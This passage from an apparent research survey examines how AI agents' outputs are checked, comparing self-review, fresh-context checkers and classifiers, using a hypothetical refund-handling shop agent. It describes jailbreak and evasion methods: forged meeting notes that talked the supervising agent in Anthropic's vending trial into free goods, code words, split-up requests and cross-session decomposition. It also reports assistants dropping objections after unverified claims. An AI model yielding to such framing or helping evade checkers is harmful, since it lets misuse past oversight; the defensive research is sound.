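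The outside models found partly different errors from the original model. One fresh review by the original model and one by an outside model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, significantly more than the 42.7% found by two fresh reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining models.

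These results suggest that starting a new session and switching to a different model have different effects. A new session removes most of a model's leniency toward its own output, because the output no longer appears as its own reply. A capable outside model has different blind spots, so it can catch errors that the first model would miss in any session. An outside model also showed little self-attribution bias in the coding tests, so either change might remove that bias. But a different model is no substitute for a new session when a customer is persuasive, because a model that reads the conversation still reads the customer's arguments.

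### How far this applies to hostile users

Most of these studies test ordinary errors, such as wrong sums, failing patches and planted mistakes, or a model's leniency toward its own work. Almost none involve someone trying to get a bad output approved. The hidden comments in the code come closest, but they were meant to get the insecure patch written, not approved. Kim and Khashabi's rebuttals were other models' genuine attempts to answer the questions. Applying these results to a hostile user is therefore an inference.

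The inference that a checker sharing the conversation is swayed too is safer for self-leniency than for framing. A model that overrates its own failing patches has no obvious reason to be stricter about an output that a customer talked it into. For framing, the inference combines findings that attackers' preparatory messages change what an agent is willing to write with findings that a user's arguments change a model's verdict on its own answer. An attacker may also be more persuasive than Kim and Khashabi's simulated users, because the attacker can keep whichever wording works.

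However, a hostile conversation can also contain signs of the attack. When Hao and colleagues tested forged histories, GPT-4o complied much less often if the forged exchanges were more obviously harmful. A checker that detects a long effort to wear the agent down might become stricter. Whether the conversation makes the checker more lenient or stricter probably depends on how well the attacker has hidden their purpose. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to give one checker the same jailbroken outputs with and without the conversation.

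### A supervisor that joined the discussion

In at least one documented case, people got a false claim past a supervising agent. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs ran small office shops in which an agent called Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the companies later added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Claudius needed Seymour Cash's approval for financial decisions. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and discussed business in a shared chat channel.

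In Anthropic's offices, the supervisor refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. After the supervisor was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some of the approved requests may have been reasonable, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the supervisor was too lenient. Anthropic concluded that the supervisor shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

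The companies then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. The Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) recounts that a reporter had needed more than 140 messages to get an earlier version of Claudius, which had no supervisor, to make everything free for a while. Against the version with a supervisor, she produced forged notes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the supervisor's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit.

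At first, Claudius told the supervisor that the notes appeared to be fabricated, and the supervisor replied that nobody should act on them unless a named colleague confirmed the meeting. After the two agents discussed the matter further, the supervisor accepted the notes, and everything in the machine became free again.

The supervisor and the attempt to deceive it were real, but nobody controlled the conditions. The forged claim reached the supervisor through the agent it was meant to oversee, the two shared a model, and the discussion went on for some time, so any of these could have been responsible. Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected the length of the discussion, at least for Claudius, whose context window may have filled up. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to customers. In a pilot that Song describes, later reviewers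 could read earlier reviewers' conclusions and only confirmed them, which suggests that a shared channel can sway a checker even without an attacker.

Later agents may be harder to fool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that a newer Andon Labs agent rejected a forged letter that editors at Fortune magazine used to test it. The letter was on hotel letterhead, named senior staff and presented a request as official. The article describes only one such letter, so it is weak evidence about how the agent would respond to a prolonged effort like the one that worked at the Journal.

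## How a check in a fresh context works and what tests of it found

In a fresh-context check, the checker never reads the conversation, so a customer's arguments can reach it only if the agent repeats them in its output. Researchers have tested versions of this check since 2023. Most of the tests use older models and single-message jailbreaks, so they measure how well a checker judges an isolated output more than how much it gains by not reading a long conversation.

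### The procedure

In the coffee-machine shop, the check begins when the agent calls the refund tool.

1. The shop's software holds the call before it reaches the payment system.
2. The software opens a new context that contains none of the messages between the customer and the agent.
3. It adds the 30-day rule, the delivery date from the shop's order records and the refund call, with a label marking the call as data to judge, not instructions to follow.
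4. The checker returns a verdict in a fixed form, such as "allowed", "not allowed" or "unclear".
5. The software releases the refund, blocks it or passes the case to staff.

The checker can be a second copy of the agent's own model, since what matters is the context. But the customer's claims can still reach a checker with a new context. If the refund call has a free-text field for the reason, the agent may write there that a manager approved an exception. A case summary written by the agent would have the same effect. The shop can avoid this by passing on only the order number and the amount, and looking up everything else itself. The label in step 3 is weaker protection, because Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its tag.

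Checking a long reply only after it is complete makes the user wait. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker from Anthropic that reduces the delay by scoring the reply at every token and stopping it once the score crosses a threshold. The software has to cut the reply off as soon as the checker flags it. When Anthropic invited people to attack the system, one of them seemed to break it completely, but only because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the checker had flagged a reply.

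The agent and the customer also shouldn't be able to argue with the verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine recent models as judges on items they were likely to be uncertain about. When the researchers repeated the question or made a trivial change to it, the judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts. When another model argued against the verdict for up to ten turns, the judges changed 62% to 91%, depending on the task. Where the right answer was known, these changes usually made the verdicts worse. The supervisor in Anthropic's office shop likewise accepted the forged notes only after more discussion with the agent.

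### What the separation guarantees

Let H be the whole conversation up to the output, including the customer's latest message. Y is the output and V is the verdict. If the rules and records stay the same, the conversation can affect the verdict only by changing the output:

H → Y → V

A result from information theory called the data processing inequality then gives

I(H; V) ≤ I(H; Y)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent, and it is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The inequality means the verdict cannot contain more information about the conversation than the output does. If the agent can only refund an order or decline, its output carries at most one bit, however long the customer argued,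 while a two-page letter can carry far more.

The same setup implies a more direct statement about the checker:

P(V = v | Y = y, H = h) = P(V = v | Y = y)

Here v, y and h are a particular verdict, output and conversation. Once the output is known, the conversation makes no further difference to the probability of any verdict. Suppose one customer asks a single polite question and another sends sixty messages about fairness, and both get the agent to make the same refund call. If the order records also match, the checker is equally likely to approve either call. It may still approve one and block the other because a model's replies are partly random, but not because of the customers' arguments.

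This only holds if the conversation can't influence the checker in some other way. An agent that can edit order records might change the delivery date at the customer's request, and the checker would then read a false date from records it treats as reliable. An exchange check gives a weaker guarantee because its input includes the customer's last message. In an in-conversation check, the verdict can depend on anything the customer wrote.

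The guarantee doesn't make the verdict correct, since a checker that approved every refund would satisfy both formulas. The attacker can also influence the check through the output itself, by getting the agent to include a reassuring explanation or write the reply in code. A refund call with an order number and an amount has almost no room for either, so the guarantee is more useful for simple actions than for long replies.

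### A worked example

The share of attacks that succeed is the probability that the agent produces the bad output, multiplied by the probability that the check misses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gives in to 60% of attacks. If a self-check swayed by the same conversation misses 90% of the bad outputs, 54% of attacks succeed. If a fresh-context check misses 20% of them, 12% of attacks succeed.

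An attacker who knows about the fresh check can ask the agent to make the output look harmless. Suppose this raises the check's miss rate from 20% to 70%. The agent may also refuse such a strange request more often, and a disguised answer may be wrong or too vague to use. The table shows one case where the disguise causes many of these failures and one where it causes fewer.

| Invented case | Agent gives in | Check misses the output | Output is usable | Attacks that succeed |
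|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check in the conversation | 60% | 90% | 100% | 54% |
| Fresh check | 60% | 20% | 100% | 12% |
| Fresh check, expensive disguise | 40% | 70% | 50% | 14% |
| Fresh check, cheaper disguise | 50% | 70% | 80% | 28% |

The disguise that reduces the model's accuracy more gains the attacker almost nothing, while the milder one more than doubles the success rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this loss of accuracy for two real attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. They had Claude Opus 4 answer GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Its accuracy was 74.2% normally, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Since guessing gives 25%, the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. Splitting up the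 request may account for some of the loss. Cunningham and colleagues take the large difference between the attacks as a sign that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

A disguise is much less useful to the shop's customer, because the payment system could not process an encoded refund call. The customer could try again, but the refund call would look the same every time, so a consistent checker would keep blocking it. Retries help more with written replies, because each attempt produces new text that the checker might miss.

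An attacker who needs many correct answers has a harder task. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a scientific process in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of such a process is 0.6%.

### Asking another model whether the output is harmful

Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) describe the simplest version of the check in *LLM Self Defense*. They put the output into a fixed prompt and asked a separate copy of a model whether the output was harmful. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, each on 100 of its own outputs and 100 of the other model's, with half of each set harmful. They also compared putting the question before the output with putting it after.

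| Checker | Model that wrote the outputs | Harmful outputs caught, question after text | Harmless outputs flagged, question before text | Harmless outputs flagged, question after text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 80% | 38% |

Both models caught nearly all the harmful outputs, but Llama 2 also flagged many harmless ones, including replies to a question about opening a spreadsheet. Putting the question about harm after the text greatly reduced these false alarms. An operator could make the same change to a checker's prompt at no extra cost.

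The detection rates are probably too optimistic. Phute and colleagues selected clearly harmful outputs from Llama 2 by hand, and they could not get a well-known attack that adds an optimized string of characters to the request to work. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) tested such strings and found that a general model asked to evaluate a text still did well, whereas Llama Guard and commercial moderation services failed. It also found that attackers could target the evaluating model, though this defence was still the strongest tested.

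In *AutoDefense*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave Phute and colleagues' method a harder test. They put 390 harmful questions to GPT-3.5, five times each, inside a jailbreak prompt that told the model to avoid the usual wording of a refusal and to start by agreeing. They then compared several checkers on the replies. The last column of the table shows each attack success rate divided by the rate without a checker, which is the share of successful attacks that the checker missed.

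| Checker | What it reads | Attack success rate | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7% | |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Output | 53.8% | 97% |
| LLM Self Defense | Output | 43.6% | 78% |
| Llama Guard | Output | 29.4% | 53% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and output | 21.3% | 38% |
| AutoDefense, one agent | Output | 9.4% | 17% |
| AutoDefense, three agents | Output | 8.0% | 14% |

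Phute and colleagues' method missed 78% of harmful outputs in this test, compared with at most 2% in their own test when the checker read the text before the question. A checker can therefore perform badly even when it doesn't see the jailbreak prompt. Adding a reminder to GPT-3.5's own instructions, without a checker, reduced the attack success rate to 22.3%, a better result than three of the output-only checks in the table achieved.

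Some of the attacks the checker missed may not have succeeded. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the replies that didn't contain obvious refusal phrases. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* that GPT-4-based judges overestimated attack success by 27% on average, partly because they counted harmful text that didn't answer the question. If Zeng and colleagues' judge made the same mistake, useless replies that the checker passed would have been counted as missed attacks, making the checker look worse than it was.

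### Splitting the check into steps

AutoDefense differs from the simpler method mainly in the steps the checker takes before reaching a verdict. The software places the output in a template with the content policy. The checker then analyses the intention behind the output, infers what the user might have asked for, and decides whether the output is acceptable. A single model can do all three steps, or separate models can each do one, with another part of the system coordinating them. If the checker rejects the output, the software replaces it with a refusal.

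Zeng and colleagues left out the user's prompt because it might mislead the checker. Most of the improvement over Phute and colleagues' method came from the steps themselves, since the version with one model already reduced the attack success rate to 9.4%. Both versions in the table used Llama 2 13B, a small open model.

Adding more models to the check often reduced one kind of error but increased another. When GPT-3.5 was the checker, going from one model to three reduced false positives from 4.4% to 1.0% but raised the attack success rate from 7.4% to 14.0%. With Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate fell from 10.9% to 3.1%, but false positives rose from 17.2% to 37.3%.

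Even the recommended version, which used three copies of Llama 2 13B, flagged 6.8% of harmless replies to ordinary requests. At the shop's 10,000 conversations a day, that rate would affect about 675 honest customers. The check took about seven seconds with three models and three seconds with one.

Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 as both agent and checker. They used the original jailbreak prompt and two others, BetterDan and JB, with 390 replies for each. GPT-4.1 read each prompt with its reply and judged whether the reply was harmful.

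| Jailbreak prompt | Models in the check | Harmful replies passed | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 of 190 | 27 of 200 |
| Original | 3 | 41 of 190 | 2 of 200 |
| BetterDan | 1 | 5 of 116 | 200 of 274 |
| BetterDan | 3 | 31 of 116 | 3 of 274 |
| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 | 110 of 175 |
| JB | 3 | 139 of 215 | 19 of 175 |

The check with three models passed nearly two thirds of the harmful outputs among the JB replies. The JB prompt asks for two answers in one reply, the first in the model's normal voice and the second as a character without restrictions. Many replies therefore began with a refusal and then gave the forbidden information. Wit and Pang think the opening refusal led the checker to treat the whole reply as acceptable. The checker had not read the prompt or any conversation, so whatever influenced it was in the output.

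This result depends partly on what counts as harmful. One of the supposedly harmful replies listed programming languages that people use to write malware, and the checker reasonably classified it as educational. The large number of blocked harmless replies may also overstate how much the check would affect ordinary users. All these replies were responses to jailbreak prompts, so many of the harmless ones were probably refusals, and blocking a refusal does little damage.

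### Working back from the response to the request

A jailbreak prompt contains a harmful request and extra text designed to get the model to accept it, such as a role to play or an instruction never to refuse. The response usually contains the requested content but not all the extra text. A model that reads only the response can therefore infer a plain version of the request. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) based a defence on this inference in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*.

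If the agent's response to the user's prompt is already a refusal, the software returns a standard refusal. Otherwise, a second model reads the response and infers the request that produced it, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several. The software then sends the inferred request to the original agent in a new context. If the agent refuses, the user gets the standard refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original response. The standard refusal always has the same wording, so an attacker learns less about which step caused it.

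In one example, GPT-3.5 received a long prompt to play a criminal mastermind planning the robbery of the century, and it wrote the plan. The second model read the plan and inferred a short request to steal from a high-value target, which GPT-3.5 refused. The method uses the agent's training to refuse plainly harmful requests, which the jailbreak had got around by changing the wording.

The guess can be wrong, so Wang and colleagues added a test of how well it explains the response:

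l = (1/N) · Σ log P(Y_i | X̂, Y_1, …, Y_{i−1})

The sum covers the first N tokens of the response. P is the probability that the agent would write token Y_i, given the inferred request and the tokens before it. A score near zero means that the response is a likely answer to the inferred request. Wang and colleagues used 150 tokens and a threshold of −2, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 14%. If the score is below the threshold, the software ignores the inferred request and releases the response. This prevents refusals based on bad guesses, but it also lets an attacker pass the check by making the request hard to infer.

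They tested the defence on 50 harmful requests with several attacks, including PAIR, which uses one model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly in response to the target's replies, and PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. For comparison, they also tested a "response check", in which the agent rated how harmful its response was in a new context. The table gives attack success rates, so lower numbers are better.

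| Attack | Agent | No defence | Response check | Inferred request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, developed without the defence | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 34% | 12% |
| PAIR, developed without the defence | Llama 2 13B | 36% | 18% | 2% |
| PAIR, developed without the defence | Vicuna 13B | 92% | 68% | 6% |
| PAIR, developed against the defence | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 54% | 24% |
| PAIR, developed against the defence | Llama 2 13B | 36% | 32% | 6% |
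| PAIR, developed against the defence | Vicuna 13B | 92% | 94% | 44% |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 92% | 70% | 30% |

The response check and the inferred request both judge the response without the user's prompt, so the gap between them must come from what the agent is asked in each. An agent that is poor at recognizing harmful text may still refuse a plain request for that text. But the ratings were unreliable for Llama 2 and Vicuna, which rated most ordinary requests as unethical, so the comparison with GPT-3.5 is the fairest.

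PAIR succeeded more often on all three agents when it could try its prompts against the defended system than when it used old prompts, and on Vicuna its success rate rose from 6% to 44%. Testing with old prompts alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it was. Of these attacks, the PAP prompts are the most like a persuasive customer. The inferred request cut their success rate from 92% to 30%, but nobody had adapted them to the defence. The PAIR results may also understate the harm that got through, because a reply counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the maximum harmfulness score of 10. For PAP, any score above 1 on a five-point scale counted.

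The defence had a modest effect on ordinary use. GPT-4's score for Vicuna's replies to 80 harmless requests fell from 6.80 to 6.34 out of 10, or to 6.11 without the test for bad guesses. The average time per request roughly doubled, but rose by only about a fifth when the software stopped the second reply after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognize a refusal. Wang and colleagues expect the method to do poorly against responses in code, and it cannot work if the agent doesn't refuse plain harmful requests.

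The same procedure might work for the shop. The software could turn the refund call into a plain request to refund the order and send it, with the delivery date, to a new copy of the agent that has the system prompt. The agent declined such a request at the start of the conversation, so the new copy would probably decline too. This is an extrapolation, since Wang and colleagues tested only harmful content, and a model may follow a shop's rules less reliably than its safety training.

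*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, October 2026) applies the idea to scoring jailbreaks. A model reconstructs the request from the response, ignoring anything the response only repeats or refuses. Another model call writes five similar but different requests. The judge compares the reconstruction with each of these and picks the one that matches the original request, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction is picked in most of the comparisons. Across three small judge models, the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% when the models judged the response directly, and from 36% to 48% with reconstruction.

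In their tests, the models failed to recover the request about 40% of the time on average when a response gave a substantive answer to a harmful request. A deployed checker has an easier task in one respect, because it can block the response if it infers any request that the agent would refuse, even if that isn't the original one. Davis and colleagues also apply the data processing inequality, here to the chain X → Y → X̂. The reconstruction can contain no more information about the user's request than the response does, which is why it leaves out most of the attacker's framing and sometimes loses the request as well.

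### An output checker paired with an input checker

Sharma and colleagues ran the largest test involving an output-only check. They trained two classifiers, models that sort text into categories. One read the user's input, and the other read only the agent's output and estimated after each token whether the full reply would be harmful. Other models wrote the training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The researchers also translated and reworded the examples and added known jailbreak techniques.

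A checker that reads only the output may find nothing wrong with a reply written in a code that the user and the agent have agreed on. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code or otherwise make the output impossible to understand without the input. The input classifier was exposed to the user's framing, although the output classifier was not.

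Of 405 people invited to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours and used many methods, including gradual escalation over several turns. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The most successful participants mainly reworded questions to sound harmless or got very long replies that happened to contain enough of the expected details.

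However, the prototype was too strict for real use, as it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The researchers compared the parts of the system on a sample of the participants' prompts. These succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier, and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. The comparison didn't include the output classifier alone, so it doesn't show how well a purely fresh-context check would have worked. The 14% is low for an unprotected model, probably because participants had softened their questions to get past the classifiers.

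A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was much less restrictive. It reduced the success of new types of jailbreak from 86% to less than 5% and added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. Running it increased computing costs by 23.7%. These tests used a fixed collection of attacks, which are easier to stop than attackers who adapt. Anthropic has since replaced the input classifier with one that reads both sides of the conversation.

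### The same checker with and without the conversation

The most direct test of a fresh context would give one checker the same jailbroken outputs twice, once alone and once with the conversation that produced them. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. In the closest older test, by Zeng and colleagues, Llama Guard missed 53% of successful attacks when it read only the output and 38% when it also read the prompt. Reading the prompt helped Llama Guard, even though the prompt was a jailbreak.

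This result may not apply to a long conversation. Llama Guard was built to read a prompt and response together, so the output alone was an unusual input for it. The prompt also stated the harmful question openly, next to instructions about how to phrase the answer. Those instructions could influence a chat model more than a classifier that only labels text. In a Crescendo attack, the user may never state the goal, and the agent appears to agree with the user in the history. In Song's review experiment, which had no attacker, a fresh reviewer scored lower when it also had the original request.

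More recently, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on reasoning tasks, rather than checking, with and without their own earlier replies in the context. GPT-4o mini succeeded on 68.8% of tasks with its replies and 89.6% without them. Mistral 7B succeeded on 6.3% with them and 35.4% without them, because when it could see its replies, it tended to keep asking for more information instead of answering. Llama 4 Scout also did better without its replies, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model's earlier replies can therefore make it perform worse even when nobody is trying to mislead it. A checker might be less affected by replies that another model wrote.

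## What a checker misses when it cannot see the conversation

A fresh-context check hides the customer's arguments from the checker, but it also hides anything else in the conversation that the checker might need. Without that information, even a very capable checker cannot judge some outputs correctly.

### Outputs that need their context

Suppose a customer of the coffee-machine shop asks, "So you'll refund me if I post it back?" and the agent replies, "Yes, that's right." The customer may later hold the shop to this promise, but a checker that reads only the reply can't tell what the agent agreed to. An exchange check could, because it also reads the question. But if the agent had listed three options several turns earlier and now answered "yes, the second one", an exchange check couldn't tell what the second option was.

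A better model can't solve this, because the same words are harmless in one conversation and harmful in another. For a given output y, the lowest error rate that a fresh-context checker can reach is

min( P(harmful | Y = y), 1 − P(harmful | Y = y) )

Suppose the agent writes "Yes, that's right" 1,000 times a day, and 30 of these replies promise a refund that the rules forbid. The checker sees only the reply, so it receives the same input every time. If it passes them all, it misses the 30 bad promises. If it blocks them all, it also stops 970 harmless replies. Blocking a random half would catch about 15 bad promises and stop about 485 harmless replies. The refund call doesn't have this problem, because it includes the order and the amount, and the delivery date is in the shop's records.

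A user and an agent can also agree on a code word. Friends planning a surprise party with an agent might call it "the dentist appointment", and the agent might later remind them to bring candles to the dentist at seven. Attackers have done the same with dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes attacks in which the model referred to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A reply about food flavorings looks harmless on its own, but a checker that also reads the request might work out what the words mean.

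In other cases every answer is harmless, and the harm comes from combining them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the benign analogy of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions seem to have little in common, and nobody who read only one answer could tell what the person was building. If the project were forbidden, a checker that judged each answer separately would have no reason to stop any of them.

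Missing context also causes false positives. An agent may tell a programmer with a frozen program to kill the parent and then its children, meaning the processes the program has started. A novelist may ask for a ransom note. A checker that can't see the request could flag either reply as harmful. But an attacker can also claim to be a novelist, so a checker that sees the claim has to assess whether it is true.

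For some subjects, context makes little difference to whether people consider a query safe. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses 41 of the 45 categories of possible harm in CASE-Bench, a set of 450 queries. Each query comes with one safe and one unsafe context, and 21 people rated each combination. In the four categories the paper left out, the ratings didn't change significantly between contexts. One was crimes involving children, where people considered every query unsafe in both contexts, and another was evading law enforcement. A fresh-context check therefore misses least where the rule is close to absolute, and more where people's judgement depends on who is asking and why.

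### Advice that is unsafe for one person

Missing context can matter even when nobody is attacking the agent. Fasting is low-risk for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, measured how often such details change the verdict on real advice. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health.

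A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the replies for safety from 1 to 7, and the researchers called a conversation high-risk if its lowest score was 3 or less. For 5,657 conversations, another model had extracted a profile of the user's health and circumstances from the user's earlier conversations. The judge scored these 5,657 conversations once without the profile and once with it.

In each country, about a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk when the judge had it. Only 5.6% to 9.9% of the high-risk ones changed to low-risk. In India, the high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.4%. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, where the high-risk share was 27.6% to 38.0% across countries without the profile and 54.8% to 68.0% with it.

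These figures may overstate the effect of the profile information, because the judge's instructions changed too. The judge now had to assess whether the reply was safe for this particular user. A model given that question and a list of someone's illnesses may become more cautious even when the illnesses are irrelevant. The scores also come from a model, not a doctor, and nobody recorded whether any user came to harm.

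In another way, the comparison understates what a fresh-context check would miss, because the judge could read the last five turns even without the profile, while a fresh-context checker would read only the reply. The profiles came from earlier conversations, so a check of the whole current conversation would have missed the same facts unless the user had repeated them. To catch this kind of harm, a checker would need a store of personal health information, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recognize as a privacy risk.

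### Separate classifiers compared with one that reads both sides

The main evidence against judging outputs alone comes from Anthropic. Its original Constitutional Classifiers checked the input with one classifier and the output with another. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways to get past both classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through a harmless text, such as a long piece of code, and asks the model to reassemble the request and respond to it. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer with code words, metaphors or riddles. Attackers could use both in the same conversation.

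Anthropic's researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt, then reads the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt still in context. They expected this to help against reconstruction too, because a scattered request often becomes recognizable once the model starts to reassemble it. They also describe the classifier as using the "full conversational context", so in a long chat it probably reads earlier turns too.

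Paid red-teamers then attacked both systems, looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
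|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Methods that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such a method | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |
| Classifier models | Claude Haiku 3.5 for input, a smaller model for output | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
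| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

The red-teamers found vulnerabilities less than half as often in the exchange system, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a chance of p = 226/921, or 24.5%, of turning up in the exchange system. The chance of finding two or fewer there is then

P(X ≤ 2) = Σ C(15, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(15 − k), for k = 0, 1, 2

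which is 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163, or about 25%. A result this favourable would therefore happen about one time in four even if the new classifier were no better. Two later Anthropic systems that also read both sides had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries and one in 198,000. Adding them reduces the corresponding chance to between 4% and 5%, but they used newer classifier models, and the researchers had changed some of the questions and the rewards.

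Even if the improvement is real, reading both sides may not be the only cause. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, so some of the improvement could come from using a stronger model. Special training doesn't seem to explain it, because the researchers used their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier without training it further for the new task.

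The protected models, Sonnet and Opus, also differed. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this shouldn't affect the comparison much, because the earlier work on Constitutional Classifiers found that a system's resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on its classifiers. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the difference between the classifier models more important.

The old system's input classifier read the user's messages, so the system also wasn't a pure fresh-context check. The experiment therefore compares reading inputs and outputs separately with reading them together. It doesn't show how much an operator would lose by removing the input. The counts don't separate attacks that disguised the output from attacks that used persuasion. A cleaner test would run the same classifier model on the same stored attacks, with and without the input.

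There are still good reasons to expect some benefit from seeing the conversation. Nobody can decode an arbitrary code word from the output alone, and the red-teamers did use code words. The exchange classifier also refused about half as much real traffic as the other system, although the researchers had set both to refuse 0.1% of a standard collection of real chats. Context may have helped it recognize harmless requests, though the two refusal rates come from different weeks of traffic.

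Disguising the output can make a model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker, as the drop in Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions showed. But neither attack in that test used a disguise that a reader would need the input to understand. Swapping a few nouns for code words defined in the input probably disrupts a model's reasoning less than splitting up the question and encoding the whole answer. The test may therefore overstate how much accuracy an attacker loses by using the disguises that a fresh-context check is worst at catching.

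### Attacks split over several sessions

A checker that reads the whole conversation can still miss an attack if the user spreads it over several conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a real case in which people used language models to help submit fraudulent job applications. They asked for a cover letter in one request and answers to interview questions in another, and each request was the same as an honest applicant's.

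Liao and colleagues tested how readily models answer such fragments. They took 600 harmful goals and had a model with its refusals removed turn each into five neutral questions. Eight other models answered the questions, and 89.7% of their answers contained no refusal. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19.2% of the time, but a partial refusal can still contain something useful. The first model then combined the answers, and the results were often more useful for the harmful goal when the answers came from a larger model in the same family. A more capable agent answers innocent questions better, which also helps someone who plans to misuse those answers.

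*Transient Turn Injection* (Rayhan and Jahan, 2026) uses separate sessions differently. An attacking model sends a harmful request, reads the reply, and sends a reworded version in a new session, so the target never has the earlier messages in its context. Each request gets nine follow-ups. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 40% for two small Gemini models. This evidence is limited because the study tested 13 mostly older models with only 50 requests each and relied on an automated judge.

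This method defeats a monitor that looks for signs of misuse accumulating within one conversation, because each conversation contains only one message. The method is less of a problem for a fresh-context check. The automated judge labelled individual responses as unsafe, so a good output checker might have stopped many of them. But when someone splits a harmful goal into harmless parts, there may be no unsafe response for the checker to find.

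Attackers use these methods in practice. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026) examines logs that AI coding assistants left on attackers' own computers. Some attackers split risky work across several sessions and files, which Talos found to be an effective way past the models' safeguards. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the targeted systems, which the models often accepted without verification. The report gives no success rates, and the logs come only from attackers careless enough to leave them behind.

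One case shows the danger of giving a checker the user's explanation. The operator of a bulk-mail service asked an assistant about sending "account update" messages to people on several mailing lists. The assistant at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of the service. The names of the lists suggested otherwise, but the assistant withdrew its objection. A checker that read this conversation would have seen the objection, but also the claim that led the assistant to withdraw it.

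Some attackers also wrote their claims into memory and instruction files, which the assistant loads at the start of each session. A new session therefore isn't necessarily a fresh context. For a fresh-context check, the operator also has to keep these files from the checker.

Attackers can also split the work between agents. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack toolkit called Hephaestus, whose operators defined more than a dozen agents with different roles. No agent had the full objective, and no task looked like a complete attack.

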